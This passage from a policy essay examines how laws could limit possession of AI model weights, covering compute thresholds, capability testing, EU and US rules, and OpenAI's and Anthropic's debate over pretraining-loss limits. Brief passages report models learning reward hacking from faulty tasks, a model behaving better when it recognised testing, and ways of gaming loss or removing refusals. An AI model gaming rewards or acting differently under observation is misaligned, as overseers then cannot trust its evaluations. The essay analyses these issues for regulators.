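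Some safeguards are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies. These aren't in the weights file, so someone who steals it can run the model without them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, but someone who has the weights can often remove it with a modest amount of further training. A test for a possession limit has to allow for this, or regulators will wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it has only been trained to refuse.

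OpenAI also ran its Critical-level biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual refusals. This version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one at predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells (0.45 against 0.42, with a cut-off of 0.75), but slightly lower at predicting how mutations would affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40, with a cut-off of 0.60). Because either version can score higher, an inspector should test both and use the better result.

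The law must also decide how hard inspectors should try to bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could achieve with the best available tools and, if it plans to release the weights, further training. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method. A possession rule needs to limit the effort, for example with a fixed budget for compute and staff, because a rule that counted everything a model might do after unlimited further training would cover almost any model. Anthropic once specified 1 per cent of compute for this work, but dropped the figure in October 2024 and now prefers to match the effort it expects from attackers. That standard is more realistic, but it makes it harder for people to tell whether their model is legal.

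### A reason to leave dangerous abilities out

To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, so it failed twice as often. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, after which it could no longer control who used them or how.

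A compute limit gives developers no reason to remove training data that produces dangerous abilities. Removing a small part of the data hardly changes the amount of compute, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold. Under a capability limit with a cut-off of 85 per cent on that test, the removal would have made a restricted model legal. Such a limit would give developers a commercial reason to find out which data and training methods produce dangerous abilities, and to leave them out.

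The result also suggests that removing data has a limited effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Some of the skills needed for hacking are probably ordinary programming skills, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed. An inspector would have to try this too before concluding that the model was safe to hold. Developers may also try to lower the score without removing the ability, which is one reason a capability limit depends on tests that are hard to game.

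## Rules that use compute first and tests second

Some proposals use training compute to identify the models worth testing, then use the test results to determine what those models' holders must do. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, and Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The two papers are not independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both.

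### Why compute goes first

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a crude measure of risk, so crossing a compute threshold should trigger light requirements, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Test results are a better measure of risk and can justify more burdensome and lasting requirements. Compute could also trigger some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, if the developer can drop those precautions once tests show they are unnecessary. America's Environmental Protection Agency similarly first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

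On this principle, a compute threshold could justify making someone register a model and store it securely, but not making them give it up. Heim and Koessler allow an exception when a threshold is so high that it affects only a few wealthy companies.

Checking compute first saves money because a careful evaluation needs experts and a lot of work. Pistillo and colleagues report that more than 200 models had used over 10²³ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite an estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025. A regulator who tested only models above 10²⁵ would avoid roughly six in seven of the evaluations needed at 10²³. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million, so a developer who crosses that line can probably afford some tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds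 Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

The cost argument also works for a possession limit, since one test covers every copy of the same weights.

The weak point of these rules is that nobody tests models below the compute threshold. Testing shows when a model above the threshold is harmless, but the regulator may not find out about a dangerous model below it until someone misuses it. The regulator therefore can't tell from its records how often the threshold misses dangerous models. Testing a random sample of smaller models would give some idea.

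Pistillo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold lower as a safety margin, because improvements made after training can be worth up to a 30-fold increase in training compute. They would consider an even lower threshold for published weights, which other people can train further and nobody can recall. But a 30-fold margin would lower a 10²⁵ threshold to about 3 × 10²³, and the regulator would then have to test many of the models that the filter was supposed to exclude.

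Another option is a separate compute threshold for models specialised in risky fields. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more developers could cross any useful threshold, and the quality of the data matters much more. Pistillo and colleagues note that, because of the word "primarily", a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and still avoid the lower threshold by adding enough other data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

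None of this addresses MIRI's worry that a test after training may come too late. Belfield's solution is to start the second stage earlier. Developers planning a frontier run would have to submit a structured argument that the run would be acceptably safe, and regulators might eventually have to approve it.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, places a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities, but the provider can try to prove otherwise.

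The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run, when there is nothing yet to test. If the total will cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

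A provider who thinks the presumption is wrong can send evidence with the notification, such as test results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, though the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, and safeguards shouldn't exempt a model from a possession limit either.

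The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, data, capabilities and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Formally, a model below the threshold with high-impact capabilities belongs in the category even without designation. But under the guidelines, only compute obliges a provider to notify the Commission until it adopts further rules. So in practice, someone at the Commission or on the panel has to notice a strong model that took little compute to train.

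The EU's definition would work badly for a possession limit because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the required level of capability to change as models improve. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would be just as dangerous after better models came out, but it might no longer count as one of the most advanced.

The category is also limited to general-purpose models. The guidelines treat training compute of 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the model's actual abilities take priority. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore outside the category if it can do little else. The same reasoning would exclude a drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn, however dangerous it was, and the Commission couldn't use its designation power to include it.

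The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A possession law would need such a list. The rules are now in force. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers.

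### The American export rule

The nearest precedent for a possession limit is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Companies based in the United States and some close allies were largely exempt. The rule limited who could obtain such a model abroad but did not stop an American company from keeping one in the United States.

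The rule had no second stage in which a developer could free a model from control by showing that it was harmless. By Heim and Koessler's principle, this was a heavy restriction to base on a measure as crude as training compute, but its high threshold meant that it affected very few models. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that only two publicly available models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in April 2025.

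Published models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best published one. This makes sense for an export rule, because a licence is pointless when a foreign buyer can download the same model or a better one. A possession limit with these exemptions would not cover the most widely held models. A developer could also avoid the limit by publishing a model's weights, and a single powerful release would exempt every weaker closed model. But without the exemptions, a new law could make offenders of everyone who had already downloaded a covered model, so the legislature would need to give them time to delete it or apply for a licence.

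The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, and told its officials not to enforce it. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule had put in a lower tier. Companies never had to comply with the limit on weights, so its withdrawal is poor evidence about whether 10²⁶ would have worked as a trigger.

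In 2026 the department restricted two models by name. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Restricting a model by name avoids disputes over how much compute was used to train it, but officials can only do this for models they already know about.

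American states have also adopted compute triggers. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements are for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits. These laws make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't restrict who may hold the weights.

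### Keeping the threshold up to date

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a fixed threshold will cover by projecting the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 30 to 40 per cent of that compute goes into training models for release, and they divide that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. They also consider a relative threshold, which covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far.

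| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within tenfold of the largest run | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

The forecasts for the fixed thresholds may be low, because the database behind them includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or expensive to train. Epoch AI projects 30 models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027 and 200 at the start of 2030. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, there would be about 105 by the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but well within their range.

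A regulator with a fixed number of testers might prefer the relative threshold, since its workload would stay about the same. The relative threshold also suits the search for unfamiliar dangers, which are most likely to appear in the largest new models. But it would work poorly as a possession limit. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a record-setting model will fall below a tenth of the new record in about 20 months. It would then become legal to hold, though it would be just as useful for making a weapon. Holders would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which its developer may not publish.

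The alternative is to set a specific compute threshold that officials can change, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let more start-ups and academics train capable models, so regulators who want to spare small developers have a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that the right threshold depends on how well society can defend itself, and that officials could raise it if models turn out to be safer than people feared.

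The EU has been discussing its compute threshold for well over a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

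The right to contest the presumption makes this delay less harmful. When the Commission weighs a provider's evidence, it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. As the best models get larger, a provider whose model is just above 10²⁵ should find it easier to win an exemption. But every such provider still has to apply, and the right to contest does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

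Changing the compute threshold is harder under a possession limit than under a reporting rule. Heim and Koessler would have American officials review the threshold at least every couple of months, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest letting agencies change it first and take public comments afterwards. That seems reasonable when the rule requires a few companies to file reports. If the rule decides what people may keep on their computers, lowering the threshold could immediately make thousands of existing copies illegal, so holders would need notice and a grace period. Raising the threshold could lift the restriction on a model that has already failed a test. Keeping a separate list of restricted models would prevent this.

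### Three models under one rule

Suppose a law requires anyone who holds a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to register it and store it securely until testers examine it. If they find that the model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, holding it requires a licence. Otherwise the restrictions end. Smaller models are unrestricted unless the regulator designates them for testing. The table compares this law with one that requires a licence for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

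| Model | Training compute | Gives substantial help with a weapon? | Compute limit alone | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and weak | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Licence needed | Free to hold after testing |
| Small and strong | 6 × 10²³ | Yes | Free to hold | Free to hold unless designated and tested |
| Just under the threshold | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Free to hold | Free to hold, and probably never tested |

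Adding tests spares the holder of the large, harmless model from needing a licence, though the holder still has to wait for the results and keep the weights secure in the meantime.

Whether the model just under the threshold crosses it depends on which training compute the law counts. If its developer used another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on post-training, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁵. The EU includes post-training, so the model would be over the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because post-training was usually a small share of the total when they wrote, so under their rule the model would stay below. If another company did the extra training, the EU would apply a separate test. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, that test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original model's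 compute.

The model is also only 8 per cent below the threshold before post-training, and two reasonable methods of estimating compute can differ by a factor of two. A prosecutor would have trouble proving which side of the threshold the model was on. This uncertainty matters less under the two-stage rule, because the first stage requires only secure storage and a test. The law could require a test for any model that might be above the threshold, which here means any with an estimate over 5 × 10²⁴.

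A margin like that wouldn't catch the small, strong model, which used about a seventeenth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would probably add well over a hundred models to the testers' workload. Designation takes much less work, but somebody has to suspect the model first. Its developer is the most likely to know what it can do and has little reason to tell the regulator. The law could require developers to report any model that does well on a short set of standard biology questions, whatever its compute. Some testing would then happen before the compute filter, with much less work than a full evaluation.

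## The proposal to limit models by how well they predict text

A compute threshold can miss a strong model whose developer used unusually good data and methods. A rule could avoid this by measuring the result of training instead of the amount of computation. Developers already have such a measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a pretrained model predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their models.

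### From probabilities to perplexity

To measure loss, a developer has the model predict a text that was not in its training data, one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next, then averages these values over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

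Suppose the text is "The kettle is on the stove", each word is one token, and the model has already read "The kettle".

| Correct next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| on | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| stove | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Total | | 4.605 |

The loss is 4.605 ÷ 4, or about 1.15. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 3.2. This means the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely words. A better model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.98 and a perplexity of 2.7. A limit on either measure is also a limit on the other, because each determines the other.

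One very bad prediction can account for most of the average loss. If the model had given "stove" a probability of 0.0001 and its other three predictions had stayed the same, its loss would have been 2.88.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because with a good predictor you need to store only the parts of a text that it gets wrong. On this view, the best way to follow AI progress is to track how well models predict.

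Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone, after which the next limit would apply. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). The proposal also calls for shared testing methods and a way for companies to verify their rivals' safety claims (Stanciuc, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

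Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because models soon answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, after which the benchmark is no longer informative. OpenAI has used perplexity for years, and drops in perplexity have reliably come before new abilities. Such drops could also be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI published its own values, measured on code from its private codebase. The table combines figures from KIberblick and from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, and adds the perplexity for each loss.

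| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation and GPT-4's with useful step-by-step reasoning. Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics came at losses below 0.8. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of progress could come in AI research as early as 2027. He expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

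Models may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about eleven weeks. This is a rough extrapolation from a few models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text.

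On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, placed the idea within a broader call to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

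Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But a loss of 0.76 doesn't show how a model compares with a person, so somebody would have to work out which losses correspond to which advantages over people. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. Pachocki hadn't given a number or a starting date either.

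### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published the company's own loss figures in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks such as programming and the developer rewards successful attempts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. A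 loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, and their scores are 130, 133 and 140. The table also includes 机器之心's figures for later models.

| Anthropic model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
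| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among the 2026 models, lower loss mostly goes with a higher score. The exception is the unreleased August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum. A model with a high loss can therefore still be dangerous, which is a serious problem for a safety limit. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period would not have counted towards a loss limit.

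Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. It uses 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the rate of progress. The 95 per cent range for the share of progress that would continue is 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models, and the estimated share could be too low if a cap made developers put all their effort into the later stages of training.

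Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game a loss limit. 机器之心 lists several ways to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or format the training data differently from the test data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure costs the developer almost nothing. To lower the finished model's score on ability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that an auditor is more likely to find.

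The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. They could take smaller pretrained models and train them much harder on rewarded tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks, and a mistake in how one gives rewards can teach the model to seek a high score by unwanted means. The company has linked faulty tasks to some of its recent safety incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait at a limit to find better ways to train models.

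Anthropic also compared four models that had gone through post-training together. An automated audit scored their misbehaviour at 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan describes this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test the main claim directly, which would require giving models of different sizes different amounts of reinforcement learning and comparing those with similar abilities.

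OpenAI has reason to worry more about pretraining. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. The two companies disagree about which danger is greater, and their published figures are not enough to decide which company is right.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside assessors would check the results. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Kaplan's measures could support that waiting period.

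### Could loss decide who may hold a model?

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to control the pace of development at companies that measure their own models. Neither proposes using loss to limit possession of models. Still, loss has some advantages over compute as a trigger for such a limit.

A model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, reflects better data and methods. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A compute threshold at that level wouldn't cover them, but their low losses distinguish them from older models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run.

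An inspector can also measure loss from the weights file, without training records. At two operations per active parameter for each token, testing DeepSeek-V3 on a million tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about twelve seconds of arithmetic for 16 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed. The inspector doesn't need to write clever prompts or give the model tools. Because developers can forecast loss before a run, they could have their security in place by the time the model crosses the threshold.

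But the loss depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "stove" into "st" and "ove", giving "st" a probability of 0.1 and "ove" a probability of almost 1. The text is as likely as before, so the total loss is still about 4.605, but it is now averaged over five tokens instead of four. The average falls from 1.15 to 0.92 even though the second model predicts no better than the first. That drop is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this.

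A law could fix the problem by dividing the total by the number of characters. The four predicted words have sixteen characters, counting the spaces before them, so both models score 0.288. Ivanov made a similar correction to compare models from different developers.

The choice of test text is harder to fix. Some texts are more predictable than others, and OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, while GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's. Comparing these numbers directly would make the 2023 model look far better. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

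A regulator would therefore need its own text. Ivanov's results are encouraging because three different mixtures of web pages, code and other material gave similar answers. But the text also has to be new to every model. If a developer trains on it, even by accident, the model's loss will fall and a weak model may end up over the limit. Keeping the text secret would prevent this, but then people couldn't check whether their own models were legal. If the regulator replaced the text regularly, it would have to work out the limit again each time.

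The limit would also be harder to apply to a stolen or seized model, because the holder may have only the finished version, after post-training. OpenAI's figures are for pretrained models, and post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, so an inspector who tested a stolen copy of o3 would probably not get 0.902. Ivanov had to leave out models whose pretrained versions weren't public. A possession law could set a separate limit for finished models, but nobody has published the figures needed to choose one.

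The holder could also deliberately worsen the model's score. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A thief could use a little further training to make a model very bad at predicting a few common words. The inspector might reverse this by briefly training the model on ordinary text, but would then have to decide how much retraining was enough, which is also a problem when testing for hidden capabilities.

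Loss also doesn't show which abilities a model has, so a loss limit, like a compute limit, would have given Moonshot no reason to remove the cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

Loss would be more useful in the first stage of a two-stage rule. Developers could report a model's loss on a regulator's text as soon as pretraining ended, and a model with a low loss would have to be stored securely and tested, whatever its training compute. That would catch some of the efficient models that a compute filter misses. It would still miss a modest pretrained model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning, so the regulator would also need to test some finished models with high losses.

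## How quickly compute and capability come apart

A compute threshold is fixed, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The faster they do this, the sooner dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold. Published estimates of this improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year. A threshold that would last several years at the lowest estimate would be out of date within months at the highest.

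### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The name is slightly misleading, because the figure also includes gains from better training data.

The usual historical estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study.

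Newer estimates use one of two methods, which Ho describes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). In one, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", the researcher picks a test score, lists the models that reach it, and keeps each one that took less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that score is falling. Aaron Scher used this method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), with a dozen score levels and models from 2023 to 2025. The median estimate was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was a factor of 57 a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

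The other method fits a formula to many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's ability score into a part that rises with the logarithm of training compute and a part that reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose better methods add 10 points to scores in a year. That equals the effect of using ten times as much compute if a tenfold increase also adds 10 points, but only about 3.2 times as much if a tenfold increase adds 20. The result depends heavily on how much additional compute raises scores, and Scher objects that the paper's main analysis estimated this from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama series.

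| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, formula | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, lines on a graph | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16–60 times; best guess 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho, 2026 | Best guess 10 times | 2–50 |

The range for the 2024 paper is wider than the one it originally reported because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. The best guesses in the last two rows are personal judgements informed by several studies. Ho adds that the guess might change from one day to the next.

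### Why the estimates differ so much

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. Scher's estimate covers the years when developers were doing this, and uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting.

Scher also measures what the post calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can reach an existing level of ability with less compute. Many researchers are more interested in a different measure, how much advances in methods improve the best models. Catch-up can be faster because developers know that the ability is possible and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. Catch-up is the relevant measure for a possession limit, since a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous whether or not better models exist.

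The data are also poor. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and few tests stay difficult long enough to show a trend. The rates at Scher's score levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. At the level with the highest rate, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The high rate reflects Grok 3's inefficiency, not a huge improvement discovered that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, while the median stayed at 16.

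A simpler comparison, between two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, also suggests a high rate. The newer model was released about seven and a half months after the older one and was more capable, despite using about a tenth of the compute. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year, though Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient. A critic in the comments thought the method unreliable but agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up. Scher had predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall twentyfold over the next year, while the critic predicted about thirteenfold.

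Developers may make progress look faster than it is by training their models for the tests. The cost of running models also provides some evidence of a lower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, algorithmic improvements cut the price of a given test score to about a third each year for models with public weights.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with the transformer design that most language models now use, and with an older design called an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The benefit of the new design grew with the size of the training run, so part of what looks like a steady series of new discoveries may come from using a few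 old ones in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that new methods introduced between 2012 and 2023 together cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of less than 100 at small scales. At the scale of large training runs in 2023, they estimate a factor of about 3,400, or 2.1 for each year. If that is right, somebody with a few hidden chips gains much less from new methods than a large company does. But the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to runs many thousands of times larger. The experiments also left out better data and post-training.

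Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among ten major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years. When smaller developers were included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These figures are noisy because they depend on the most efficient model anyone happened to build, but a possession limit has to account for those models.

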